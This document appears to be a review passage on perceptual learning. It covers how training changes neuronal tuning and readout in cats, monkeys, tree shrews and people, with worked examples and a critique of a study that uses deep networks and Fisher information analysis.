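Training can also change which stimulus neurons prefer without changing the width of their tuning. Ren and colleagues trained four adult cats for about forty days to report the orientation of faint stripes. The stripes had a spatial frequency of 1 cycle per degree, so one light and one dark stripe together filled each degree of the visual field. The cats learned to see fainter and finer stripes. In the trained eye, the finest stripes they could reliably identify went from 1.08 to 1.46 cycles per degree on average.

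The researchers then recorded from 190 V1 neurons in three of these cats and 183 in four untrained cats. The trained cats' neurons preferred finer stripes, averaging 0.70 cycles per degree compared with 0.55 in the untrained cats. In the trained cats, 15.3% of neurons preferred a frequency close to the trained one, compared with 6.6% in the untrained cats. Neither the width of the tuning curves nor contrast sensitivity differed significantly. The trained cats' neurons had a better signal-to-noise ratio, and cats whose neurons fired less without a stimulus tended to have improved more.

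All the cats were anaesthetised during the recordings, so attention cannot explain these differences. But Ren and colleagues did not record from the cats before training, and in their main tests they counted every neuron as a separate observation. This can make a difference between three animals and four others look more certain than it is. They contrast their result with an earlier study of cats trained on coarser stripes, in which V1 neurons became more sensitive to contrast and the cats did not learn to see finer detail.

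Adab and colleagues found a shift in preferences much later in the visual system, in the posterior part of the inferotemporal cortex. They had trained two monkeys to tell apart two orientations 90° apart, which was hard only because visual noise almost hid the pattern. They later showed the monkeys eight orientations and recorded from 178 neurons. In both monkeys, more neurons than expected preferred one of the two trained orientations. Each monkey had trained on a different pair, so a general preference for particular orientations, such as vertical edges, is an unlikely explanation.

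In one of the monkeys, the researchers also recorded from 66 neurons on the untrained side of the brain. Of these, 25% preferred a trained orientation, the share expected by chance for two orientations out of eight, compared with 44% on the trained side. Tuning was also narrower on the trained side. Adab and colleagues measured it with an index that is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every orientation and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. The median was 0.30 on the trained side and 0.14 on the untrained side. The shift in preferences and the narrower tuning therefore occurred together, though the evidence about tuning width comes from a single animal.

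Adab and colleagues checked whether attention was responsible by having the monkeys judge the colour of a small spot elsewhere on the screen while the striped patterns appeared. The neurons still separated the trained orientations better than untrained ones. With moderate noise, an ideal observer of a typical neuron would have identified the orientation correctly 76% of the time for the trained pair and 66% for an untrained pair. The variability of the responses relative to their average was nearly the same for trained and untrained orientations, so the advantage came mainly from larger differences between average responses.

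Training does not always change inferotemporal neurons in this way. Hoffman and Logothetis cite earlier work in which training on orientation left the neurons' tuning unchanged. They also describe reverse hierarchy theory, which could account for such differences. According to this theory, learning begins in the later stages of the visual system and works back towards earlier ones until it reaches neurons that already respond selectively to the relevant property.

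### Shape tuning in the inferotemporal cortex

Months of practice with very similar objects do not always narrow neurons' tuning. In *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, Suzuki and Tanaka (2011) trained two monkeys with nine animal-like figures that differed in 57 measurements, such as arm length and torso width. The measurements varied together, so the researchers could place the figures on a flat, triangular map. Each corner held a group of three similar figures, with one at the corner and one a short way along each adjoining side.

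In the coarse task, the monkeys had to notice a change from one group to another, which they learned within two months. In the fine task, they had to notice a change within a group. This took another three or four months, and one monkey was still correct only 82% of the time and the other 74%. Suzuki and Tanaka compared 157 neurons recorded during training on the fine task with 150 recorded while the monkeys did only the coarse task.

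The researchers analysed only responses recorded during the coarse task, even in the period of fine training, so the monkeys were doing the same task in both sets of data. One monkey went through the coarse period first and the other went through the fine period first, so any difference caused by longer experience with the figures would have gone in opposite directions in the two animals.

Suzuki and Tanaka measured selectivity in three ways. They counted the figures that drove a neuron to more than half its maximum response, and calculated two standard indices of how unevenly a neuron's responses are spread across the figures. None of these measures differed significantly between the two periods, in either monkey or in both together. Responses also fell off with distance from the preferred figure at about the same rate in both periods. The results showed no sign of the narrowing that one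 might expect from such long training on fine differences, though they don't rule out a small change, especially as the two periods involved different neurons.

Fine training did change how the responses were arranged. More neurons responded most strongly to a figure at a corner of the triangle, and their responses declined in a more consistent direction across the map. Their tuning became more monotonic, meaning that responses tended to keep rising or keep falling along a dimension instead of peaking in the middle. The increase in corner preferences was significant for the two monkeys together, but for only one separately. The more consistent direction is better supported, because it was significant in both monkeys after fine training and in neither during the coarse period, although one came close in that period.

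Monotonic tuning has an advantage unrelated to tuning width. A neuron whose response rises steadily along a dimension responds differently to figures at different points on it, while a neuron that peaks in the middle may respond equally to two very different figures on opposite sides of its peak. The steadily rising neuron also responds predictably to a new figure that falls between two familiar ones, so a change to monotonic tuning could help both discrimination and generalization.

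Suzuki and Tanaka found some support for this in the neurons as a group. When they reconstructed the map of figures from the neurons' responses, the sides of the triangle were straighter after fine training. The average angle at points along the sides was 161°, compared with 134° in the coarse period (a perfectly straight side would give 180°). Removing 20 monotonic neurons from the data distorted the triangle more than removing 20 others. Hoffman and Logothetis describe similar tuning in monkeys that had seen many computer-generated faces. A neuron's response tended to be stronger the further a face was from the average face.

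### How tuning becomes narrower

Training can narrow the tuning of inferotemporal neurons by weakening their responses to less preferred images, sometimes by a large amount. Hoffman and Logothetis report that the least preferred of the trained images can push a neuron's firing below its resting rate. If this happens in many neurons, each image activates a smaller share of them, unless training also causes other neurons to start responding to the trained images.

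This kind of narrowing does not always require a task. Hoffman and Logothetis note that inferotemporal neurons can become more selective after an animal simply sees the images repeatedly. A similar effect may occur in mice. *Inhibitory interneurons in visual cortical plasticity* describes an experiment in which mice learned to start running when they saw a particular orientation, to avoid a mild shock. Responses in layer 4 of V1 became sparser, but the same happened in mice that only watched the stimuli. To show that training on a task narrows tuning, an experimenter therefore has to compare trained animals with animals that saw the same stimuli equally often without the task.

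Training can weaken a neuron's responses without making the neuron better at the task. *Top-Down Inputs Enhance Orientation Selectivity in Neurons of the Primary Visual Cortex* simulates this in a model of V1 where training increases a form of inhibition that scales responses down. In a neuron that preferred the trained orientation, the tuning curve became lower and narrower, but its slope hardly changed. In a neuron that preferred a different orientation, the width fell by more than the height, so the slope increased. For example, if height and width both fall by 20%, the steepest slope stays the same, but if height falls by 10% and width by 25%, the slope rises by 20%. An experimenter who measured only width would find sharper tuning in the neuron that preferred the trained orientation, even though a decoder would have no steeper response to use.

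Learning can also strengthen responses. Rainer, Lee and Logothetis (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on the Function of Monkey Extrastriate Visual Cortex*, trained monkeys to identify natural images partly obscured by visual noise. V4 neurons came to carry more information about these images through a specific increase in their activity.

Schumacher and colleagues (2022) found a selective increase of this kind in V1 as tree shrews, small mammals with sharp eyesight, learned a visual task. In the experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *Spot the Difference*, the animals received juice for licking when they saw lines at one orientation and had to hold back when the lines differed from it by 22.5°. The researchers imaged many individual V1 neurons over several days as the animals learned, which avoids the usual problem of comparing separate groups of trained and untrained animals.

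The difference between the brain's responses to the two orientations grew, mainly because the response to the rewarded lines increased. The increase occurred in neurons that preferred the rewarded orientation or orientations slightly beyond it, on the side away from the unrewarded one. These neurons are useful for the task because they respond much more to the rewarded lines than to the unrewarded ones. For example, a neuron with a peak of 20 spikes per second, a width w of 20° and a preferred orientation 10° beyond the rewarded one gives 17.6 spikes per second to the rewarded lines and 5.3 to the others. If training raises the first response by 20%, the gap grows from 12.3 to 15.8 spikes per second, even though the response to the unrewarded lines stays the same.

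The changes persisted when the tree shrews were not doing the task. The animals also became better at some other orientation discriminations and worse at others, as expected from the changes in their neurons. Adjusting a representation for one discrimination can therefore make it less useful for another, even a closely related one.

### Which neurons change

The results from tree shrews, like those of Schoups and colleagues, suggest that training mainly alters the neurons that can contribute most to the task. Sanayei and colleagues' data largely fit this idea, but information about hard contrasts grew most in channels that, early in training, distinguished easy contrasts well and hard ones relatively poorly. Learning helped the channels with the most room to improve, so an experimenter could not have identified them by choosing those that best distinguished hard contrasts at the start.

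Recent recordings show that the idea does not hold for every task. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two monkeys for 15 days to find a row of aligned bars among randomly oriented bars. The row always had the same orientation. When the researchers rotated it by 90°, the monkeys' accuracy fell almost to its starting level, so the learning was highly specific. An array of 48 electrodes in V4 recorded the activity of small groups of neurons throughout.

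Guo and colleagues found that training improved responses to the row even at sites that did not prefer orientations close to that of the row, which suggests that the change was not limited to the most suitable neurons. In the monkey with enough tuned sites to test this, they measured how well the activity separated a row from pure noise, relative to the variability of the responses. This measure rose by 60% at sites that preferred orientations within 45° of the row and by 55% at the other tuned sites, a difference well within chance. In the other monkey, sites with little or no orientation tuning also improved. The researchers averaged each site's tuning curve across days, so their results do not show whether orientation tuning became narrower.

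Training did not change the first 95 milliseconds of the response, which mostly reflect signals arriving from earlier areas. The improvement came later, when signals from higher areas can feed back to V4. Guo and colleagues therefore propose that training strengthens this feedback, which reaches neurons regardless of their preferences but arises only when the trained stimulus appears. They acknowledge that timing alone cannot prove where a signal came from, and that attention may contribute. They limit their claim to tasks in which the animal has to combine information from across the visual field. They accept that learning simpler tasks, such as discriminating the orientation of a grating, may depend on adjustments to the tuning of selective neurons.

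Other results count against a strict version of the idea. In Ren and colleagues' cats, neurons preferred finer stripes whether or not they were tuned to the trained orientation. Adab and colleagues found that neurons preferring an untrained orientation separated the trained pair better than their preferences alone would predict. They also cite three studies in which training on the direction of motion, depth or an animal's own heading did not change the tuning of neurons in two motion-processing areas, even though these neurons seem suited to the tasks. However, Ren and colleagues cite an older study in which such neurons became more sensitive to the direction of motion.

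Changes in the neurons most useful for the task are therefore most plausible when an animal practises a fine discrimination along one simple dimension. The form of the change also seems to depend on the task. Ghose and colleagues found slightly fewer V1 neurons that preferred the trained orientation, while Adab and colleagues found more such neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. The two studies examined different areas, but their tasks also differed. A neuron that peaks at the trained orientation is of little use for a fine discrimination, but it is among the most useful for a choice between two orientations 90° apart, because it responds strongly to one and weakly to the other.

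## What practice changes in people: the representation or its readout

Practice could improve performance by changing the representation, meaning how sensory neurons respond to the stimulus, or the readout, the later stage that weighs those responses to reach a decision. A better readout improves performance without making any sensory neuron more selective. Researchers can rarely record single neurons in healthy people, so they usually have no tuning curves to compare before and after practice. They try to infer what changed by testing which other tasks improve along with the practised one, or by scanning the brain, which measures the combined activity of many thousands of neurons.

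### Why specific learning pointed to early visual cortex

People who practise judging small differences in tilt get better at it, but often only under the conditions in which they practised. In *Human perceptual learning in identifying the oblique orientation*, Schoups, Vogels and Orban (1995) had people practise identifying a slanted orientation. The improvement was specific to that orientation and to the trained place in the visual field. Other experimenters found learning specific to the direction of motion, the fineness of a pattern or even the trained eye.

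These limits resemble the orientation tuning and small receptive fields of V1 neurons, as *Decision-making processes in perceptual learning depend on effectors* points out. V1 is also the only part of the cortex where signals from the two eyes are still separate. Many researchers therefore concluded that practice had changed V1. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* describes one version of this theory, in which training narrows the orientation tuning of V1 neurons.

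However, specificity does not show where the change occurred. Vertical and horizontal lines activate largely separate groups of V1 neurons. Practice with vertical lines could sharpen the first group's tuning, or it could strengthen the connections from that group to the decision stage. Neither change would help with horizontal lines. Petrov, Dosher and Lu, in *The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning* (2005), set out what each account predicts when someone trains on one task and then tries another:

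| Sensory neurons for the two tasks | Connections to the decision | If the representation changes | If the readout changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | Little transfer | Little transfer |
| Separate | To the same decision stage | Little transfer | Little transfer |
| Shared | Separate | Training on one task affects the other | The tasks can improve independently |
| Shared | Shared | The tasks affect each other | The tasks affect each other |

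Most experiments on specificity belong in the first two rows, where the accounts agree, so the third row is more informative. Ahissar and Hochstein (1993) showed people arrays of short lines and had them either find the one line with a different orientation or judge whether the whole array was tall or wide. People improved at both tasks, but practice on one hardly helped with the other, even though the pictures were the same. In Crist and colleagues (1997), practice produced a 65% improvement in judging whether two lines were aligned, but only about a 10% change in orientation discrimination. If both judgements depend on the same orientation-tuned neurons, as Petrov and colleagues think plausible, sharper tuning in those neurons should have affected both.

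### A model in which only the readout learns

Petrov and colleagues built a model to test whether changes in readout could explain human learning in detail. It takes the same images people see and classifies a striped patch as tilted left or right. Its 35 sensory units cover seven preferred orientations, from 45° left of vertical to 45° right, at each of five spatial frequencies, with tuning widths typical of V1 neurons in monkeys. The model scales each unit's activation by the activity of the others, which keeps responses from growing without limit as contrast rises, and then adds noise. Training never changes the units' tuning.

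A single decision unit adds up the 35 activations a₁ to a₃₅, each multiplied by its own weight:

u = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₃₅a₃₅ − b + noise

The model answers "right" if u is positive and "left" if it is negative. The term b corrects for a recent excess of either answer. If the model has answered "right" too often over the last fifty trials or so, b rises and makes that answer less likely. The weights start proportional to each unit's preferred tilt, because people already perform well above chance on the first trial. The model still has to learn which units are most useful for the patch it is classifying.

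After each trial, the model receives the correct answer and adjusts every weight by

Δwᵢ = η · aᵢ · F

where F is +0.5 if the answer was "right" and −0.5 if it was "left", and η is a learning rate of about 0.0015. The adjustments shrink as a weight nears its upper or lower limit. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together.

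Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.4 when the patch tilts right and 0.2 when it tilts left. Ignoring the limits, a pair of trials, one of each kind, raises its weight by 0.0015 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2), or 0.00015. After a thousand such pairs, the weight has grown by 0.15. If a unit has an activation of 0.4 in both cases, its weight rises and falls by equal amounts and so stays about the same. The decision therefore comes to depend more on the informative units and is less affected by noise in the others.

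The same process explains why learning can be specific to the trained stimuli. Each connection comes from a unit that responds only to certain stimuli. If practice strengthens connections from units tuned to fine, nearly vertical stripes, it does little for coarse or horizontal stripes, which activate other units. Changes in the readout can therefore produce the same specificity as changes in V1 neurons.

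### Switching the background

Petrov and colleagues compared the model with 13 people who practised for eight days, completing 1,200 trials a day. On each trial, a striped patch tilted 10° left or right of vertical appeared for 75 milliseconds on a background of visual noise. The patches and the task stayed the same throughout, but the background texture leaned mostly left in some blocks of trials and mostly right in others, switching five times.

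The researchers measured performance with d′, the distance between the two stimuli for the observer in units of the observer's noise. For the patches with the highest contrast, the fitted curve rose from about 1.3 towards 2.4. After every switch, d′ dropped by about 40% of the total gain from practice, then recovered within a few hundred trials. The drops were as large at the end as at the beginning. If people had learned a separate set of connections for each background, the drops should have faded as both sets improved.

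The model reproduced the learning curves and the repeated drops. The best weights differ between backgrounds because a unit that responds strongly to leftward texture does not reliably indicate the patch's tilt when most of the texture leans left. Each switch therefore leaves the model with weights suited to the previous background. The model also matched an odd human result, in which people became slightly less accurate as the patch's contrast increased if the patch leaned the same way as the background.

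Sharper tuning alone seems unlikely to explain these drops, because the patch activates much the same neurons on either background. But the experiment does not show that sensory tuning stays fixed in every kind of learning. The two orientations were 20° apart, and noise and low contrast made the task hard, so people had little need for the steeper tuning that helps separate orientations only a degree or two apart.

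Learning that changes the readout may not find the best weights. If more sensory neurons prefer one of two stimuli than the other, an ideal readout would compensate by giving more weight to the smaller group. *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* (2024) reports that such an imbalance biases what people learn, whereas theories of retuning and of reweighting both normally assume that learning makes performance optimal.

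### Recording the decision stage

Monkeys offer a more direct test because researchers can record from their sensory and decision areas as they learn. In *Neural correlates of perceptual learning*, Law and Gold (2008) trained two monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots and answer with an eye movement. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons represent motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps turn what the animal sees into an eye movement.

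As the monkeys improved, the responses of LIP neurons to motion changed, but the sensitivity of MT neurons to motion did not. The link between MT responses and the monkeys' choices strengthened early in training, as expected if the decision stage was learning to rely on the relevant MT neurons. Law and Gold (2009) later showed that a model that reweights MT responses based on reward could account for the learning.

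This is stronger evidence than a pattern of transfer, because the recordings show the sensory signal staying the same while performance improves. But it covers only one kind of task, telling apart dots moving in opposite directions, which MT neurons already distinguish well. Adab and colleagues' monkeys also practised telling apart two very different stimuli in noise, but neurons in their inferotemporal cortex did change.

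Experiments with people also suggest that learning extends beyond the visual areas. According to *Decision-making processes in perceptual learning depend on effectors* (2024), changes in decision-making during perceptual learning depend on the effector, the body part a person uses to answer. Sharper tuning in V1 should help whether someone answers with a hand or an eye movement.

### Unlocking transfer with a second task

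In *Complete transfer of perceptual learning across retinal locations enabled by double training*, Xiao and colleagues (2008) had people practise judging contrast at one place in the visual field and an unrelated feature, such as orientation, at another. Contrast learning normally transfers poorly to a new place, but after the second kind of practice it transferred completely to the second place, where people had never practised judging contrast. If contrast practice had sharpened only the neurons that cover the first place, the improvement should have stayed there.

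This result is hard to explain if learning consists of sharper contrast responses in neurons that cover the first location. The simplest readout model also fails to explain it, because practice had not adjusted the connections for contrast at the second location. Xiao and colleagues propose that people learn about the feature in a brain area that does not depend on location, and separately learn to deal with local conditions, such as noise, at each location. The orientation task would provide the second kind of learning.

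Later work supports the idea that specificity depends on what happens under the untrained conditions. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* attributes it to how much stimulation and attention the neurons for those conditions receive. In the orientation experiments in *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning* (2018), learning largely transferred to a new position if people had already seen the stimulus there during an irrelevant task.

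Harder tasks and longer training tend to make learning more specific, and *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning* links specificity to gains late in training. Perhaps early practice mainly improves a general readout, while later practice changes representations closer to the sensory input, as reverse hierarchy theory proposes. But Harris, Gliksberg and Sagi found that position specificity disappeared when they prevented adaptation, the temporary loss of sensitivity from seeing the same stimulus repeatedly. Some of the specificity may therefore come from how repetitively experimenters present stimuli.

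### Imaging the visual cortex

Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls with neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Early imaging studies of training gave contradictory results. Schwartz and colleagues (2002) trained one eye on a texture task for a single session and found a stronger response in early visual cortex to stimuli shown to that eye. Schiltz and colleagues (1999), who measured blood flow with another method, found a weaker response to the trained orientation after ten sessions. Petrov and colleagues warn that people perform better after training, so scans taken before and after differ in how well people do the task as well as in how much they have practiced.

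The total response may be the wrong thing to measure, because if neurons respond less to stimuli they don't prefer, the total can fall while the pattern across voxels becomes more distinctive. *Cortical network modulations associated with prolonged training of the multiple object-tracking task* (2025) suggests that this could reconcile the conflicting scan results. It found that, in people who practised following several moving objects at once, the overall signal stayed constant while patterns of activity differed between conditions.

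In *Perceptual learning selectively refines orientation representations in early visual cortex*, Jehee and colleagues (2012) found that practice changed how the visual cortex represents orientation. Twelve people practised detecting small changes in the orientation of stripes on one side of the visual field, for an hour a day over at least 20 days. Their sensitivity roughly doubled at the trained orientation and place, with little improvement elsewhere. The average response in the visual cortex did not increase, but voxel responses in V1, V2, V3 and V4 distinguished the trained orientation better at the trained place. People whose voxel responses changed more also tended to improve more.

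These results are the best reason to doubt that human learning happens only in the readout. They do not show that neurons became more narrowly tuned, because a voxel contains neurons with many different preferences. Suppose 55 of every 100 neurons in a voxel prefer vertical lines and 45 prefer horizontal ones, and each responds with 10 to its preferred orientation and 2 to the other. The total response per 100 neurons is 640 to vertical lines and 560 to horizontal ones. If training makes each neuron more selective, so that it responds with 10.8 and 1.2, the totals become 648 and 552, and the voxel distinguishes the two orientations better.

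If one neuron in the hundred switches its preference from horizontal to vertical while all the tuning curves keep their shape, the totals are exactly the same. Both changes also leave the voxel's average response at 600, so the scan cannot be used to distinguish them. Neurons in Ren and colleagues' cats shifted their preferences without narrowing their tuning, so the second kind of change is a real possibility. A voxel can also become more reliable because its responses vary less from trial to trial.

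Attention could also produce a more distinctive pattern, if people attend more closely to the trained orientation. *Recurrent Processing Drives Perceptual Plasticity* tested this by scanning the layers of V1 separately in people who had trained on fine orientation discrimination for five days. After training, responses to orientation had changed in the superficial layers. Eight of the participants returned for another scan in which they saw the same stimuli but had to detect changes in contrast, a task matched in difficulty to the first. The change in the superficial layers remained, so it does not depend on people judging orientation during the scan.

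The researchers also found stronger connectivity from these superficial layers to the parietal cortex, which contributes to decisions. The middle layers of V1 did not show the same change in orientation responses, which fits the monkey results for layer 4. Practice may therefore change both processing within V1 and the pathway from V1 to areas involved in decisions. However, the control scan included only eight people, so a modest effect of the task would have been hard to detect.

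### Reweighting inside the visual system

Discrimination can improve without the representation becoming more accurate. In *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, Szpiro, Burlingham and colleagues (2025) studied motion close to horizontal, which people see as further from horizontal than it is. Training helped people tell such directions apart but did not correct the distortion. For example, if someone sees directions of 4° and 8° as 10° and 15° on average, less variable responses would make the two easier to tell apart, but both estimates would still be wrong. Either less noisy sensory neurons or a readout that removes more of the noise could produce this result, so it does not show whether training changed the representation or its readout.

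Recent theory favours reweighting but makes it harder to distinguish from sharpening. The main computational models in the 2025 review *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity* all attribute learning to changes in the weights of connections from lower to higher visual units. In one of them, Integrated Reweighting Theory, these changes filter out stimulus noise and reduce noise within the brain. The review adds that training may refine representations in later visual areas, which could alter processing in earlier ones.

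Reweighting the connections from one visual area to another can itself narrow tuning. For example, a V4 neuron might add the responses of three V1 neurons with preferred orientations of −20°, 0° and 20°, each with a width w of 15° and the same height. If all three connections have a weight of 1, the V4 neuron's response at 20° is 79% of its response at 0°. If training lowers the two outer weights to 0.3, that figure drops to 58%. The V4 neuron is now more selective, although nothing in V1 has changed. This may partly explain why monkeys trained on orientation show clearer sharpening in V4 than in V1.

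## Changes across whole populations in networks, people and monkeys

After training, a V4 neuron may have narrower tuning, less variable responses and weaker correlations with its neighbours all at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped the animal. This is easier to work out in artificial networks, because researchers can measure every unit before and after training. Wenliang and Seitz (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Modeling Visual Perceptual Learning*, were among the first to compare a deep network with neurons from trained monkeys. They trained the image classifier AlexNet to judge orientation, and tuning slopes in its second layer steepened when the orientations differed by 1° but not when they differed by 5°. They suggest that Schoups and colleagues found changes in V1, and Ghose and colleagues did not, because Schoups's monkeys had learned to see much smaller differences.

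*Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* compares people and networks trained to recognise objects in visual noise. People improved after 400 to 800 trials, and training on just a few hundred noisy images made the networks much more robust.

In *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models of visual perceptual learning*, Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to artificial networks, brain scans of people and recordings from monkeys. They concluded that practice works mainly by making responses less variable.

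### Training a network on orientation

Cheng and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, kept its first five layers and replaced the rest with a single readout unit. The network received two striped patches, a reference and a target tilted 1° away from it, and was trained to classify the direction of the tilt. The researchers first trained it on clean images at full contrast and used the result for their "before" measurements. They then continued training with ten levels of contrast and eight levels of visual noise. They used four reference orientations and trained ten networks on each.

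Training improved the network's accuracy at almost every combination of contrast and noise. It also reduced the contrast needed to reach a given accuracy, by a similar factor at every noise level, as practice does in people.

Several changes known from animal experiments appeared together in the network. Tuning curves became modestly narrower in layers 1 to 4. The Fano factor, the variance of a unit's responses to one stimulus divided by their mean, fell in all five layers. Noise correlations between units also fell overall in all five layers, though they weakened only between units with similar tuning and strengthened between units with opposite tuning. As in the earlier two-neuron examples, both of these changes in correlation should help a decoder.

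Linear Fisher information, which measures how well a weighted sum of responses separates two similar stimuli, rose in layers 3 to 5. It didn't rise significantly in layers 1 and 2, even though tuning had narrowed there. Layer 5 gained information even though Cheng and colleagues report narrower tuning only in layers 1 to 4. Wenliang and Seitz did find greater selectivity in layer 5 after training on 1° differences, but they used a different index and different training images, so whether layer 5 sharpens may depend on the measure or on details of the training.

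The network adds no noise of its own, so its responses to a given orientation vary only because each image contains fresh visual noise. The drop in variance therefore means that units respond less to that noise, or less to everything. In the first case, they have become more selective in a useful sense, because the noise is irrelevant to the task, but an orientation tuning curve doesn't show this change.

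### Four ways to separate two sets of responses

To find out which changes produced the gain in information, Cheng and colleagues treated the units' responses on each trial as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Repeated presentations of a stimulus produce a cloud of points, because the responses vary. A decoder can tell two stimuli apart if their clouds overlap little.

Training can reduce the overlap in four ways. The centres of the clouds can move further apart, which Cheng and colleagues call signal enhancement. The clouds can shrink, because the units' total variance falls. The line between the centres can rotate towards a direction in which the clouds are thin. The clouds can also become thinner along that line and thicker elsewhere, while their total variance stays the same.

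All four appear in the formula for linear Fisher information once it is written in terms of the clouds' own axes:

J = (m² / δ²v) · Σ cos²(αᵢ) / ℓᵢ

Here m is the distance between the two centres, δ is the difference between the stimuli, and v is the average variance. The sum runs over the axes of the clouds. For each axis, αᵢ is its angle to the line between the centres, and ℓᵢ is the variance along it divided by the average variance. Doubling the distance quadruples the information, and halving the average variance doubles it. Rotation and changes in shape affect only the sum. (Cheng and colleagues also divide by the number of units, to get the information per unit.)

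Tuning curves determine where the centres lie, so a change in tuning can alter the distance between them, the direction of the line, or both. Narrower tuning doesn't correspond to any one of the four changes.

Cheng and colleagues divided the gain in information among four quantities. They calculated the information using the values from before training, then replaced the distance with its value after training, recalculated, and credited the difference to distance. They did the same for the average variance, then the direction of the line, and finally the shape of the clouds, keeping the earlier replacements each time.

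The distance between the centres didn't grow significantly in any layer and shrank slightly in the first two, so it added almost nothing to the information. The variance fell in all five layers, which raised the information in almost all of them. The line between the centres rotated by about 50° to 70°, which seemed to add more information, but the change in shape largely cancelled that gain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the drop in variance accounted for most of the increase in information, while changes in tuning and in noise correlations contributed little overall.

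### The same analysis in other systems

For a second network, Cheng and colleagues took the first six layers of C3D, which recognises actions in video, and trained them to judge whether a cloud of dots moved 4° clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference direction. Information rose in layers 4 to 6. In layer 6, which they describe in most detail, the variance and the noise correlations fell, while the distance between the centres didn't grow significantly. The four steps contributed in much the same proportions as in the orientation network.

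The researchers then studied 22 people who had practised fine judgements of motion direction for ten days and had their brains scanned before and after. They examined six visual and decision-related areas, treating each voxel as a unit. After training, a decoder was better at separating the trained direction from an untrained one in two areas that respond strongly to motion, V3A and hMT+. In both, the variance of the voxels' responses fell, while the distance between the centres stayed about the same. The line between the centres rotated by about 55°.

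For monkeys, they reanalysed the V4 recordings that Sanayei and colleagues had made as two animals learned to judge contrast. They compared the first four training sessions with the last four, using only test contrasts within 3 percentage points of the 30% sample contrast. Information increased, while the Fano factor, noise correlations and total variance fell. The fall in variance again accounted for most of the gain in information.

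The results from the three systems agree closely, but the sources of variance differ between them. In the orientation network, the variance comes entirely from noise in the images. The monkeys saw clean patterns, so most of the variability must have arisen between the eye and V4 or within V4. In the scans, it also includes noise from the scanner and from small head movements. A network that learns to filter visual noise is therefore at best an analogy for a monkey whose neurons become more reliable across repeats of the same image.

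### Whether the order of the steps matters

Cheng and colleagues take the four steps in a fixed order, and another order could give different credit. For rotation and shape, it can even reverse the result. Suppose a population has two units, and the centres of the clouds are 1 apart. Before training, the line between the centres runs along the clouds' long axis, where the variance is 4. The variance along the short axis is 1. Training turns both the line and the clouds by 90°, so the line still runs along the long axis. If the stimuli differ by 1, the information is 1/4 before training and 1/4 afterwards. The stepwise method nevertheless finds two large effects:

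| First step | Before training | After first step | After both steps | Credit to rotation | Credit to shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

Cheng and colleagues found a gain from rotation and a loss from the change in shape, which looks like the pattern in the first row. They note that the two effects can cancel, and only the combined effect doesn't depend on the order.

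The result for variance is more robust. The formula multiplies 1/v by everything else, so halving the average variance doubles the information wherever the step comes in the order. The absolute gain still varies with the order, and in the example it is 0.25 if the step comes first or last but 1 if it comes between the other two. If we compare ratios instead of differences, the conclusion that the spread contributed more than the distance holds for any order.

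The stepwise method also gives misleading results when responses change scale. If training halved every response in a layer, the distance between the centres would halve and the variance would fall to a quarter, but the information would stay the same. The method would record a large loss from the shorter distance and an equal gain from the smaller spread. The Fano factor would also halve, so it couldn't reveal the error.

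Something like this may have happened in layers 1 and 2, where both the distance and the variance fell and the information hardly changed. It can't explain the gain in later layers or in V4, where the variance fell without a matching drop in distance. Discrimination depends on the squared distance divided by the variance, and that ratio improved there.

### What the samples can show

The small p-values are weaker evidence about other networks and other monkeys than they appear. In the networks, Cheng and colleagues ran their tests across the four reference orientations or directions. Every orientation network started from the same pretrained weights, so the results show that the effect holds for several orientations, but not that it would appear in a network that started from different weights. In the monkeys, they averaged across the two animals and ran the tests across six test contrasts.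 All six comparisons used the same two monkeys, the same electrodes and the same 30% sample, so they are far from independent.

The monkey data are also more consistent with an effect of distance than the conclusion implies, although the spread may still matter more. The distance between the centres increased with training, but the increase just missed significance (p = 0.054). The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 2.41 in favour of a change, which is weak evidence. Greater distance would be expected, because Sanayei and colleagues had already found steeper slopes at 30% contrast in these recordings.

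Cheng and colleagues also chose the 100 milliseconds of each monkey's response in which decoding had improved most. This choice makes them more likely to find a gain in information, but it doesn't obviously favour one explanation of that gain over another. They report that other windows gave similar results.

With 22 people, the scans are more likely to represent a wider population, but the effects are small. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the expected direction. The p-values for the improvements in decoding and information in V3A and hMT+ were between 0.014 and 0.032, above the 0.008 threshold that a standard correction for examining six areas would set. All 22 people trained, so there was no untrained group to show whether voxel responses become steadier just from having been in a scanner before. The analysis also used the 60 voxels in each area that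 responded most in the first scan. Some of them probably ranked that high by chance, and their responses would tend to be weaker, and perhaps less variable, in the second scan even without training.

A more serious problem is that people trained to detect differences of a few degrees, but the analysis of the scans compared two directions 90° apart. If a neuron prefers a direction 20° away from the trained one, practice could make its tuning curve much steeper at the trained direction while barely changing the average difference between its responses to that direction and to one 90° away. The finding that distance didn't increase is therefore weak evidence about whether tuning for small differences improved.

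### Redundancy between neurons

Cheng and colleagues found weaker noise correlations after training. Earlier experiments had also found lower average correlations in the visual cortex of trained animals, and many researchers concluded that learning improves performance by removing shared noise. Liu and colleagues tested this idea in V4 by measuring redundancy directly, and found that redundancy increased with learning, although removing shared noise should have reduced it.

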